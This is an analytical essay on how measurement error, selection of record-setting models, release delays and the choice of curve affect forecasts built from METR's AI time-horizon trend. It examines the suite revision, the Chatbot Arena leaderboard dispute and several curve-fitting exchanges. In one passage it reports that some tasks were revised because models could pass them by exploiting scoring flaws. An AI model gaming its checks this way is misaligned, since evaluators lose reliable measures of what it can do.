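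If a suite happens to contain many tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon because models share such errors. The average correlation between models' results across tasks is about 0.73. METR's bootstrap accounts for these shared errors by measuring all the models on the same redrawn set of tasks before fitting each new trend.

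In the six-model example, if half the variance of each model's error is shared by all the models and half is specific to that model, the interval narrows to 1.1–2.4 years. If all of the error were shared, the interval would be 1.2–2.1 years.

But the errors only partly cancel when models are far apart in ability. GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds depends on single-step questions that take people a few seconds, while o3's horizon of 110 minutes depends on projects that take hours. An unlucky choice of long tasks would therefore distort o3's horizon and barely change GPT-2's. The long-run slope gets its precision from the old models, which share the least error with the new ones.

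### Errors that differ between old and new models

An error that changes with release date biases the fitted slope. If the inflation in measured horizons grows by a tenth of a doubling each year, the slope will be too steep by a tenth of a doubling per year, and adding more models to the fit will not correct it.

An error in the newest model's estimate alone can also shift the forecast date substantially. In the six-model example, if the last model's estimated horizon is twice its true value and the other five are correct, the slope rises from 3 to 3.36 doublings a year and the line at the last model rises by half a doubling. The crossing then comes four months early, exactly as it would if all six estimates were twice their true values. For thresholds further away, the single error shifts the date more than the shared error does.

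METR found a clear case when it applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes from public software projects. Annotators had sorted these tasks into time ranges by estimating how long each would take an engineer with a few hours' familiarity with the code. METR converted each range into a single length, using 3.9 minutes for the "under 15 minutes" group. Its contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks from that group, a geometric mean of 33. On two tasks from the one-to-four-hour group, they averaged 132 minutes, close to the assigned 120. Compared with the contractors' times, the assigned lengths were therefore about eight times too short for the easy tasks and roughly right for the harder ones.

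Weak models mostly complete easy tasks, so their horizons suffered most:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 18.2 | 5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| o1 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the time horizon doubled 2.6 times on METR's tasks and almost 6 times on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues report a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. Six tasks is a small sample, but the pattern in the table is what such an error would produce.

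METR's own human times may have a milder form of the same problem. Reading instructions and working out how to submit took up much of the recorded time on short tasks. Subtracting that time would shorten the horizons of models from around 2023 but hardly change those of recent models, so the trend since then would be steeper. METR also leaves out failed human attempts. People fail more often on long tasks, so the recorded lengths of those tasks are the most likely to be too short. Kwa and colleagues say they may therefore be underestimating the pace of improvement.

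Other errors make the measured trend too steep. The regularization mistake that METR (2026) corrected in March had inflated horizon estimates more for recent models than for earlier ones. If the correction lowered estimates by a percentage that grew steadily from zero to 20% over two years of model releases, it would reduce the slope by 0.16 doublings a year and lengthen the doubling time from 131 days to 139.

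Uneven task difficulty also complicates the slope. Nguyen and Fithian, who found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates almost coincided with horizons calculated by a version of METR's method, and matched them better than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. The steady rise in ability therefore doesn't depend on the conversion to human time, but the date when models cross a threshold does, because the threshold is a number of hours. METR's longest task takes 30 hours, so nobody knows how quickly difficulty rises between there and a 167-hour threshold.

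### When random noise biases the slope

Random errors in the logarithm of the horizon make the fitted slope less precise but don't bias it, provided the errors are unrelated to release date and nobody chose the models for their high scores. If METR repeated its measurements many times with new errors, the slopes would average out to the true one, but the crossing dates would average out slightly too late, because underestimating the slope delays the date by more than overestimating it by the same amount advances it.

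Errors in the horizontal variable do create a bias, which statisticians call attenuation. They spread the points out sideways without any matching change in height, so the fitted line becomes flatter. For a large sample,

expected slope = true slope × V / (V + u²)

where V is the variance of the true dates and u² is the variance of the errors in them.

Release dates are public, but a forecaster may want to know when developers achieved a capability, and the delay between training and release differs from model to model. If that delay has a standard deviation of three months, the slope in the six-model example would fall by about 12%, from 3 to 2.65 doublings a year. With twelve models over six years, it would fall by only 2%. Kwa and colleagues replaced release dates with estimated training dates in one of their checks, and they describe their results as largely robust to the checks as a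 whole.

Attenuation matters more in the earlier step, where METR fits each model's success rate against task length. Task length is measured in human time, which METR knows only roughly, so the fitted success curves are too shallow. This hardly changes most models' 50% horizons, but METR's SIMEX correction shortened that of Opus 4.6 by 36%, or 0.64 doublings. The noise can therefore make the trend over time steeper by lengthening the newest horizon while hardly changing the older ones. An error of that size in the last of the six models would raise the slope from 3 to 3.23 and move the crossing nearly three months earlier.

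### METR's 2025 sensitivity analysis

Kwa and colleagues tested how far different kinds of noise could shift the forecast date for AI reaching a one-month horizon. For each kind, they randomly altered the data 10,000 times, refitting the trend and recording the date each time. They resampled the tasks, the runs and the models. They also tried ten combinations of task weighting and regularization, and multiplied each task's length by a random factor that varied as much as the human times did.

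With all of these combined, the middle 80% of the dates covered about two years. In the first version of the paper, they ran from late 2028 to early 2031, with a central estimate of late 2029. The range is longer on the late side, as Fieller's method would predict. In the version with o3, they ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030, with a central estimate of mid-2029. The choice of tasks and the variation between runs contributed most of the spread.

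The central date also depends on where the extrapolation starts. Kwa and colleagues started from the fitted line, but o3 was well above it. The threshold is 6.5 doublings above o3's 110-minute horizon. At 207 days per doubling, an extrapolation from o3 reaches the threshold around the end of 2028, about half a year earlier than one from the line.

The two-year width of the 80% range is best read as a minimum. The analysis leaves out any future change in the trend and any difference between METR's tasks and real work. Kwa and colleagues think most of their uncertainty comes from these two factors. The analysis also treats errors in human times as independent across tasks. Independent errors largely average out over 170 tasks, but a tendency to underestimate the length of all long tasks would not. When METR fitted the trend to only 2024 and 2025 models, the forecast moved about two and a half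 years earlier, more than the width of the 80% range.

### The January 2026 suite revision

In January 2026, METR enlarged its task suite and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, in effect repeating the experiment with partly new tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised another 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring had errors or models could pass by exploiting a flaw.

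For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days (95% interval 129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). This raises the estimated growth in horizons from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year.

This happened because the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The gap between the earliest GPT-4 version and Opus 4.5 grew from 5.7 doublings to 6.5.

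On the old figures, a one-month horizon was 5.1 doublings beyond Opus 4.5 and would arrive 2.3 years after its release. On the new figures, it was just under 5 doublings away and would arrive after 1.8 years. The forecast date became about six and a half months earlier, and less than three weeks of that came from Opus 4.5's longer horizon. The rest came from the steeper slope, which was partly due to models from 2023 turning out to be weaker than METR had thought.

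The new doubling time is just inside the old interval, but METR points out that this is less reassuring than it seems. The interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but most of the tasks stayed the same. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the revised trend measures a slightly different quantity. The set of models also changed a little between the two fits.

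The trend since 2019 barely changed when METR added tasks to its suite, with a doubling time of 196 days before and after. METR hadn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it kept their old estimates, and these three early points keep the long-run slope from changing much. Mixing estimates from two suites could introduce a differential error. This error is probably small for the weakest models, because all the added tasks came from the part of the suite with tasks of one minute or longer, far above GPT-2's horizon.

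Some readers took the revision as news about AI progress. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* says it shows that METR's estimates of progress "have gotten a lot faster". The post also says the current rate suggests a median of three years to artificial general intelligence, though it expects the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027. The old estimate it cites, the seven-month doubling time, hadn't changed. The shorter-run estimates had, but no model had become more capable between the two measurements.

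### The November 2026 re-analysis of human times

ErnestScribbler's re-analysis examined a different source of error, the human times, and carried the uncertainty in them through to the horizons and the trend. This made the confidence intervals for the horizons 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

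We would expect this pattern if errors in human times are mostly common to all models. The level still matters for forecasts. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at 131 days per doubling. For a one-month horizon, which is five doublings beyond Opus 4.5, a 10% error in the doubling time moves the forecast date by only about two months. The slope error equals the level error when the threshold is 12 doublings away. Starting from Opus 4.5, that threshold corresponds to tasks that would take a person about 11 working years.

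The result is also more reassuring about the slope than the January revision, when the doubling time fell by a fifth. ErnestScribbler changed the times attached to the tasks, while METR mostly changed the tasks themselves. Together, the results suggest that the choice of tasks distorts the slope more than errors in their times do, at least for trends that cover only a few years.

METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, but this remains untested. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones. ErnestScribbler says this could change the doubling time and has asked METR for the data needed to check. If the people on the multi-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those on tasks of a few minutes, correcting for this would add one doubling to the 6.5 between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, and would shorten the doubling time by about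 13%.

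## Does fitting only record-setting models bias the trend?

Forecasters usually want to know what the best AI will be able to do, so they fit trend lines to models that set a record when released, as Epoch AI does with its index. For its first chart, METR evaluated 28 models and fitted the trend to the 15 it labeled state of the art, according to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026).

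Nobody can observe true capability, so models set records on measured capability. Of two equally capable models, the one that happens to be better suited to the task suite is more likely to set a record. Record-setting models' capabilities are therefore overestimated on average, even when the measurement errors across all models average zero. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

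*Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) gives an extreme example in which a thousand programs each guess the results of 20 coin flips. Each program would be right half the time in the long run, but there is an 18% chance that at least one gets 18 or more right.

### The expected maximum

Suppose n models come out at about the same time with the same true capability, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest score exceeds the true capability by

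σ · g(n)

where g(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables. With two models, the higher score equals their average plus half the gap between them. The expected gap is 2σ/√π, so g(2) is 1/√π, or 0.56. For most larger groups g(n) has to come from numerical integration. The table uses an error of 0.7 doublings and a trend of three doublings a year.

| Equal rivals | g(n) | Overstatement (doublings) | Forecast too early by |
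|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 1.6 months |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 2.4 months |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.81 | 3.3 months |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 4.3 months |

The upward bias grows more slowly with each model added to the comparison. It can't exceed σ√(2 log n), where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise and n is the number of models. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) derives this standard bound for models tested on shared data. Since σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent test items, halving the bound takes four times as many items.

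### From level to slope

The last column of the table assumes that the number of rivals and the size of the errors stay the same from year to year. Every record is then too high by the same amount, so the slope is correct but the forecast date for every threshold is too early by the same number of months.

The fitted slope changes only if the overstatement, σ · g(n), changes over time. Suppose σ stays at 0.7 doublings while n, the number of equally capable models in each period, rises from two to ten over two years. The overstatement grows from 0.39 to 1.08 doublings, which adds about 0.34 doublings a year to the fitted slope. If the true slope is 3 doublings a year, that is an error of 11%.

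The true trend will cross a threshold five doublings above the latest models' true capability in 20 months. A line fitted only to the record-setting models starts 1.08 doublings too high and rises at 3.34 doublings a year, so it crosses the threshold in 14 months. The high starting level accounts for more than four months of that six-month error, and the steeper slope accounts for less than two. The slope's share is larger for more distant thresholds.

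Growing measurement errors have the same effect as a growing number of competing models. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5 implies a standard deviation of about 0.5 doublings, and its interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, implies about 0.9. If five equally capable models had been competing at both times, with fully independent errors, the overstatement of the record would have risen from 0.6 to 1.1 doublings.

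The first model in the dataset causes a smaller distortion. It sets a record automatically, so its measurement error averages zero. Every later record-setting model had to beat a measured score, which favors models whose scores were too high by chance. A short series of records will therefore rise slightly too steeply even if competition and noise are constant.

Selecting only record-setting models also makes the data look less noisy than they are. If σ is the standard deviation of the error in a single measurement, the best score among ten equally capable models has a standard deviation of only 0.59σ, so the scatter around a line fitted to records understates the measurement error. A forecaster who estimates σ from that scatter will get an interval that is too narrow as well as too early.

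### Why 11% is an upper bound

The calculation assumes that the rival models have equal true capability. De la Pena and colleagues prove that any real difference between models can only reduce the bias, because a model that is well behind would need an improbably lucky measurement to score highest. At three doublings a year, a model that led four months ago is already one doubling behind, or 1.4 standard deviations in this example, so older models soon stop being serious rivals.

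Ho and colleagues find several developers near the frontier of Epoch AI's index. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, Google took first place on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on the 20th and regained it on the 21st. But ten equal rivals at once is a high number to assume. The seven new models METR added to its chart between February and May 2026 came from only three developers. If the number of equal rivals had risen from two to five rather than to ten, the extra slope would be 0.21 doublings a year, or 7%.

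Errors that all the models share don't affect which one scores highest. If half the variance of each error is shared, the independent part has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings instead of 0.7. The rise from two to five competing models then adds 0.15 doublings a year, about 5% of the true slope.

Ordinary statistical uncertainty in the trend is larger than the effect of selection bias. Ho and colleagues fit their trend to record-setting models and get 0.55 index units a year (on the original version of the scale), with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67, or roughly 20% either way. Selection bias still matters because it always pushes the estimated level up, and it grows with the number of close competitors.

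METR's January 2026 suite revision provides a rough check for this bias. If luck had inflated the newest records most, re-estimating them on a partly new set of tasks should have lowered them. But the horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell. Most of the tasks stayed the same, so the revision can't rule out the bias, but it suggests that other errors affected the slope more.

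### Measured and corrected bias

Møllersen and Holsbø calculated the winner's curse for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. In their main example, 1,000 classifiers each have a true accuracy of 90% and are tested on 3,000 items. The top score averages 91.73%. This average rises to 92.94% with a test of 1,000 items and falls to 90.96% with 10,000.

More realistic assumptions reduced the overstatement in this example, which was originally 1.73 percentage points. Spreading the true accuracies evenly between 87.5% and 90% reduced it to 1.30. Keeping the accuracies equal but making the classifiers tend to succeed on the same items reduced it to 1.40. With both changes it was 1.01, so more than half of the bias remained.

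A lucky record can also hide real progress. In the main example, a new classifier with a true accuracy of 91.05% is significantly better than all of its rivals but has only a 10% chance of beating the average top score, so it would usually be missing from a chart of records.

Møllersen and Holsbø also re-estimated the best true performance in three competitions on Kaggle, a site where teams submit predictions for a hidden test set. They looked for a set of true accuracies whose expected top score matched the winning score. In a contest to predict obesity risk, the winner scored 91.16%, but the estimated best true accuracy was 90.62%. About a third of the 3,498 teams scored higher than that. In a contest to diagnose diseased cassava leaves, the winner was so far ahead of the other teams that the estimate was the same as the winning score.

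The largest correction, from 0.949 to 0.898, was to the winning score in a melanoma contest. This contest used a different measure, the chance that a program ranks a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion. The scores were noisy because fewer than 2% of the images showed melanomas. But Møllersen and Holsbø say the calculation overstates the bias because it treated the teams as independent.

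In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, which was how accurate a system would be if it sent every question to whichever of 21 language models was best at it. The usual method runs each model several times on a question, picks the model with the highest average, and counts that average as the achievable score. With ten runs per model, this overstated accuracy by 1.2% on average across 16 benchmarks, and by up to 8.7%.

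Fowler and colleagues corrected the estimates in two ways. They recalculated the score with different numbers of runs, fit a curve to the decline and extended it to infinitely many runs. They also used a statistical model to infer how hard each question is and how good each language model is at each topic. In simulations, the bias followed a simple power law only after about 50 runs, so a correction based on ten runs is itself uncertain.

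More runs would reduce noise less in time-horizon estimates, because a model's runs on the same METR task mostly give the same result. Shrinking the record scores toward the trend is another possible correction.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

In 2025, people argued publicly about whether the winner's curse matters in practice. Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous answers to their question and ranks models by the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that developers could test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, though its summary gives a gain of 100 points from only ten.

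LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disagreed. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says that it falls to zero as new votes come in. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width Singh and colleagues had chosen. That width combined real differences in quality between variants with noise in the votes. Choosing a variant that really is better is not a bias, so only the part of the gain that comes from noise counts as one.

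Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. LMArena replied that the two confidence intervals overlap. With intervals of about 20 points either way, two identical submissions should differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a developer who published only the higher score would still gain about six points, on average, from luck.

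LMArena's argument is more convincing than its critics' where there are thousands of votes and new ones keep arriving. Time horizons don't meet those conditions, because METR has few tasks near the frontier and doesn't routinely retest record-setting models on new ones. LMArena also made a concession to the critics. If a developer tests more than ten models at once before a release, LMArena plans to mark the published score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in.

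### Which models get tested

Selection starts before anyone fits a trend, because evaluators choose which models to measure. METR prioritizes evaluations that inform assessments of autonomy-related risk, and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. If it chooses models because they did well on other benchmarks, this creates no winner's curse, because their luck on those tests doesn't carry over to METR's tasks.

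Gaps in coverage matter more. If METR skips the strongest model of a period, a weaker one may count as the record-setting model instead. When the gaps are recent, the fitted line ends too low and rises too slowly, which makes forecast dates too late. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's public plot on the old suite ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. A forecaster who still used that plot in the autumn had no points for the summer's releases.

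### Effort spent on drawing out ability

METR chooses each model's scaffold using the small separate set of tasks it runs before a full evaluation. Sometimes it picks the developer's own, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The separate set prevents the winner's curse, which would return if METR tried four equally good scaffolds on the final tasks and kept the best result. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a similar separation for prompt tuning, after finding that the winner's score can be too optimistic when the same questions are used for both tuning and scoring.

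Unequal effort by evaluators can still bias the slope. In METR's comparison of two agent systems, switching systems changed individual estimates by up to about a third, or 0.4 doublings. If newer models gradually gained an advantage of that size over two years because evaluators had better tools for them, the slope would be too steep by 0.2 doublings a year and forecast dates would be too early. A forecaster predicting what models can do with the best tools of their day may count that gain as progress. If evaluators instead test a new model in a hurry with tools built for older ones, its score is too low and forecast dates move later.

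Developers can also train models for the test itself. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. LMArena responded that ArenaHard, unlike the live leaderboard, is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge. METR's suite is also fixed, though most of its tasks are private, which makes them harder to train for. If training for the test became more common over time, it would make forecast dates too early.

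### Unreleased models and release dates

METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public. Developers have stronger models before then, so a trend fitted to public models lags behind the strongest existing models. According to the website Globaia's summary of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR found a steeper benchmark trend than Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models.

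How much a release delay matters depends on what is being forecast. If developers always release a model six months after it reaches its final capability, a trend fitted to release dates correctly predicts when a capability becomes public, but its date for when the capability first exists is six months late. The slope is correct in both cases.

A changing delay does affect the slope. If the delay shrinks from six months to two over a two-year record, the chart shows 28 months of development in 24 months. A true rate of 3 doublings a year then looks like 3.5, and forecasts that extend the line give dates that are too early once the delay stops shrinking. If the delay grows from two months to six, the chart shows 20 months of development in 24 months, so the rate looks like 2.5 and the forecast dates are too late.

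Release delays can also affect which models count as records. If a developer finishes the most capable model in existence but holds it back, and a rival releases a better one in the meantime, the delayed model won't set a record when it comes out. A trend fitted only to record-setting models will therefore omit it.

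## How much does the choice of curve change the date?

The intervals worked out so far all assume exponential growth, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If growth is speeding up or levelling off, the line gives the wrong date, however accurately METR measures each model.

### The candidate curves

Forecasters have mostly fitted five kinds of curve to METR's data. In the formulas below, h is the time horizon, t is the release date, and the other letters are constants to be fitted.

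| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | log h = a + b·t | The doubling time never changes |
| Quadratic | log h = a + b·t + c·t² | If c is positive, the doubling time keeps shrinking |
| Power law | log h = a + b·t^γ, with t counted from a chosen start | Faster than exponential if γ is above 1, slower if below |
| Hyperbolic | h = A / (t₁ − t)^q | The horizon becomes infinite at date t₁ |
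| Logistic | h = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t_m))) | The horizon levels off at L |

A hyperbolic curve describes progress that speeds up further progress. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the horizon, q is 1 and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If it rises with the square root of the horizon, q is 2 and each doubling takes 71% as long. Either way, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The *AI 2027* forecast used a similar schedule of shrinking doubling times.

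A logistic curve starts out looking exponential. Long before the turning point t_m, it is almost exactly

h ≈ L · e^(k(t − t_m))

Doubling the ceiling L and moving t_m one doubling time later leaves this expression unchanged, so early data can't determine the ceiling. The logistic is only 11% below its initial exponential three doubling times before the turning point, and 50% below it at the turning point. METR's intervals usually extend a factor of two in each direction, so a single model's result wouldn't clearly show levelling off until about the turning point.

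METR rejects logistic fits for two reasons. The algebra supports the first, that these fits are sensitive to small differences in early data. The second, that growth hasn't slowed, is weaker because a logistic curve hardly slows until shortly before its turning point.

### Why curves that agree on the past disagree on the future

In the earlier six-model example, the models came out over two years, horizons rose by 3 doublings a year, and each measurement had an error of 0.7 doublings. Suppose the true path bends slightly upward:

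log₂ h = straight line + 0.5 · (d² − 0.47)

Here d is the number of years from the average release date, and the 0.47 keeps the average height the same. Over the two years of data, the bent curve is never more than 0.27 doublings from the line, well under half the measurement error. Beyond the data, the d² term makes the gap grow quickly. The line takes 1.7 years to reach a threshold five doublings above its level at the last model, while the bent curve takes just over one year. For a threshold ten doublings up, the times are 3.3 and 2.0 years. An equally slight downward bend flattens the curve less than two doublings above the last model, so it never reaches either threshold.

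With six such models, the bend would have a standard error of about 0.7, too large to tell an upward bend of 0.5 from no bend. Spreading the six models over four years would halve the slope's standard error and cut the bend's standard error to a quarter. That only works if one smooth curve describes the whole period, but Epoch AI finds a clear acceleration around 2024.

### Four curves, one dataset

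Jonas Moss ran this comparison in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the Bayesian re-analysis mentioned earlier, using METR's data on models up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Moss used item response theory to estimate the models' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the trend together, whereas METR fits a trend to finished horizon estimates. The analysis assumes that difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take and that ability follows a curve over time, with random variation for each task and each model.

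Moss changed only the ability curve between fits, trying a straight line (exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve. This S-curve caps ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, whereas the logistic in the table above caps the horizon itself.

| Curve | One-month horizon: mean date (95% interval) | 125-year horizon: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
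| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The S-curve almost never reaches either threshold. The one-month threshold appears to be a calendar month of about 730 hours, not METR's working month of 167, because with a working month the fitted dates would imply time horizons far too short for late-2025 models. The exponential curve reaches 167 hours about nine months before it reaches 730.

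Switching from the exponential to the quadratic moves the one-month date by 10 months and the 125-year date by 31 months. The 10-month shift is smaller than the exponential's 14-month interval. For the 125-year threshold, the quadratic's mean date is a year and a half before the exponential's interval begins. A forecaster who can't choose among the three curves has to allow for any date from mid-2028 to late 2033, and the S-curve adds a chance that the crossing never happens.

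### What the predictive scores could test

All four curves had a Brier score of 0.067, which is the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome. Moss also compared them by leave-one-out prediction, which estimates the probability a fit would give each result if that result were missing from the data, then adds up the logarithms of those probabilities. The four totals were within about 6 points of each other.

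These scores are a weak test of the trend's shape. When one result is missing, the fit can still estimate that model's ability from its results on many other tasks, almost regardless of the curve. The scores would reveal a bad account of task difficulty much more readily than a wrong curve. To test the curve, a forecaster would have to predict the performance of models released after the data end.

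The power law allows growth either faster or slower than exponential. Its estimated exponent was above 1, so within that family the data don't support slower growth. But the S-curve, which speeds up before it levels off, fitted about as well. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. His estimate of that date was very close to his starting assumption, which means the data held almost no information about it.

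### The exchange with METR's statisticians

METR's Thomas Kwa replied in the comments that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, while Moss had used only the newer task suite. Kwa guessed that an exponential or a power law slightly faster than exponential would fit the whole period best. Moss added the older results and found that the curves' leave-one-out totals were even closer, within about 3 points of each other. The early models also added a kink that none of his smooth curves fit well. He still preferred the newer data for forecasting. That is reasonable if the early pace no longer applies, but it leaves a shorter record for judging the trend's curvature.

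Most of the discussion was about the 80% time horizon. Moss distinguished a typical task of a given length from a randomly chosen one. He estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as a task 4.7 times longer. Such tasks lower the average success rate, so a model's 80% horizon is much shorter for random tasks than for typical ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, he estimated about 5 minutes for random tasks and 110 minutes for typical ones, while METR's figure was 42 minutes.

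Moss argued that METR measures the typical version and so overstates the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. Kwa answered that METR fits its curve to all tasks of each length, including hard ones, so its figure is closer to the random-task version. Moss conceded that he had misdescribed METR's method but doubted that it matched either definition.

Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, built his own Bayesian model, and its 80% horizons were about twice METR's. He suspected that Moss's low figures came from tasks whose human completion times are guesses. A bad guess makes a task look unusually hard or easy for its length, and Moss's single measure of spread included that error. His explanation is plausible because people have timed few of the longest tasks, and it makes the claimed tenfold overstatement doubtful.

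Once the threshold is far away, the choice between typical and random tasks affects the forecast date less than the choice of curve. With exponential growth, switching from typical to random tasks delays an 80% horizon of one month by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030, and delays a 125-year horizon by the same amount. Choosing the exponential over the quadratic delays the one-month date by 12 to 21 months, depending on the definition, and the 125-year date by 34 to 44 months.

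Moss warned that his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler later included the errors in those times and found that they barely changed the doubling time, so any single interval probably leaves out more uncertainty by ignoring the choice of curve than by ignoring those errors.

Newer measurements haven't settled which curve is right. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would reach 730 hours in roughly April 2028. That date is between the mean dates for the exponential and the power law, and inside all three intervals. The new tasks may be easier or harder for their length than the old ones, which would shift the date.

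### Errors in hours or in logarithms

Curve fitting usually means minimizing squared errors, and the result depends on whether the errors are measured in hours or in logarithms of hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes, and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had one of 8.6 minutes. On a linear scale, a curve that misses both by 20% has errors of 27 minutes and 1.7 minutes, so GPT-5's squared error is about 250 times as large. Giving GPT-2 a horizon of 200 seconds instead of 2 adds no more to the total squared error than missing GPT-5's horizon by 2.4%. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage errors count equally.

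Fitting a curve to the logarithms of time horizons works better than fitting it to the horizons in hours. Least squares works best when every point has about the same error, and METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, which makes them about equal in logarithms. If anything, the errors are proportionally larger for the newest models, which is a reason to give those models less weight, but fitting in hours gives them nearly all the weight.

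A forum exchange in 2025 showed how fitting curves on different scales can make one falsely appear to fit better. One user fitted a hyperbolic curve and an exponential to METR's horizons, found that the hyperbolic had a much smaller error, and suggested shorter timelines and perhaps a near-term singularity. Another user read the code and noticed that the first had fitted the hyperbolic to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. The second user then fitted both curves on both scales.

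| Curve | Total error when fitted to horizons | Total error when fitted to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 0.21 | 6.9 |
| Exponential | 0.11 | 1.29 |

The original post had compared 0.21 with 1.29, which are in different columns. Within either column the exponential fits better, and the first user accepted the correction. The better fit doesn't rule out a future singularity, because a hyperbolic curve with a large q and a distant t₁ is almost identical to an exponential over the observed range. The second user also tried a double exponential, whose growth rate grows exponentially. It was nearly indistinguishable from the plain exponential on past data but gave much faster growth afterwards. An S-curve, helped by an extra parameter, fitted the past slightly better than either and gave much slower growth.

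### An S-curve with its turning point in June 2025

The error scale also explains much of a more prominent claim. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of METR's 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's turning point was 6 June 2025, whereas METR's original paper had placed it far in the future.

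A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. The fitted curve's turning point is in mid-2025, when measured horizons were about two hours (110 minutes for o3 in April and 137 for GPT-5 in August), so the curve levels off at roughly four hours and never reaches a one-month horizon.

Ge and his co-authors reported a mean squared error of 27 for their logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. The units are evidently minutes squared, which makes the typical errors about 5 and 18 minutes. But they fitted the logistic to minimize this error, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the data. The logistic also has three parameters, one more than the exponential. METR's interval for GPT-5 alone is more than 200 minutes wide, so the difference between 5 and 18 minutes is too small to show which curve is closer to the truth.

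Another result in the same comparison shows that we can learn little about the curves from these errors. Ge and colleagues also fitted a more flexible exponential model, which includes a plain exponential as a special case. If they had minimized the same error for both, the flexible model could not have done worse. Its error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's curve, because they had fitted it to the AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks. They acknowledge that the different fitting methods make the comparison unfair, and they call continued exponential growth plausible.

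Their case for a plateau also rests on a theory about what drives progress. They treat a model's horizon as a product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base term stands for the underlying language model. The reasoning term stands for training a model to work through a problem step by step, and it is zero for models without that training. Each follows its own logistic curve. On this account, base models improved quickly and then slowed, and reasoning kept total growth going from late 2024. Progress levels off once reasoning slows too, unless another breakthrough sustains growth.

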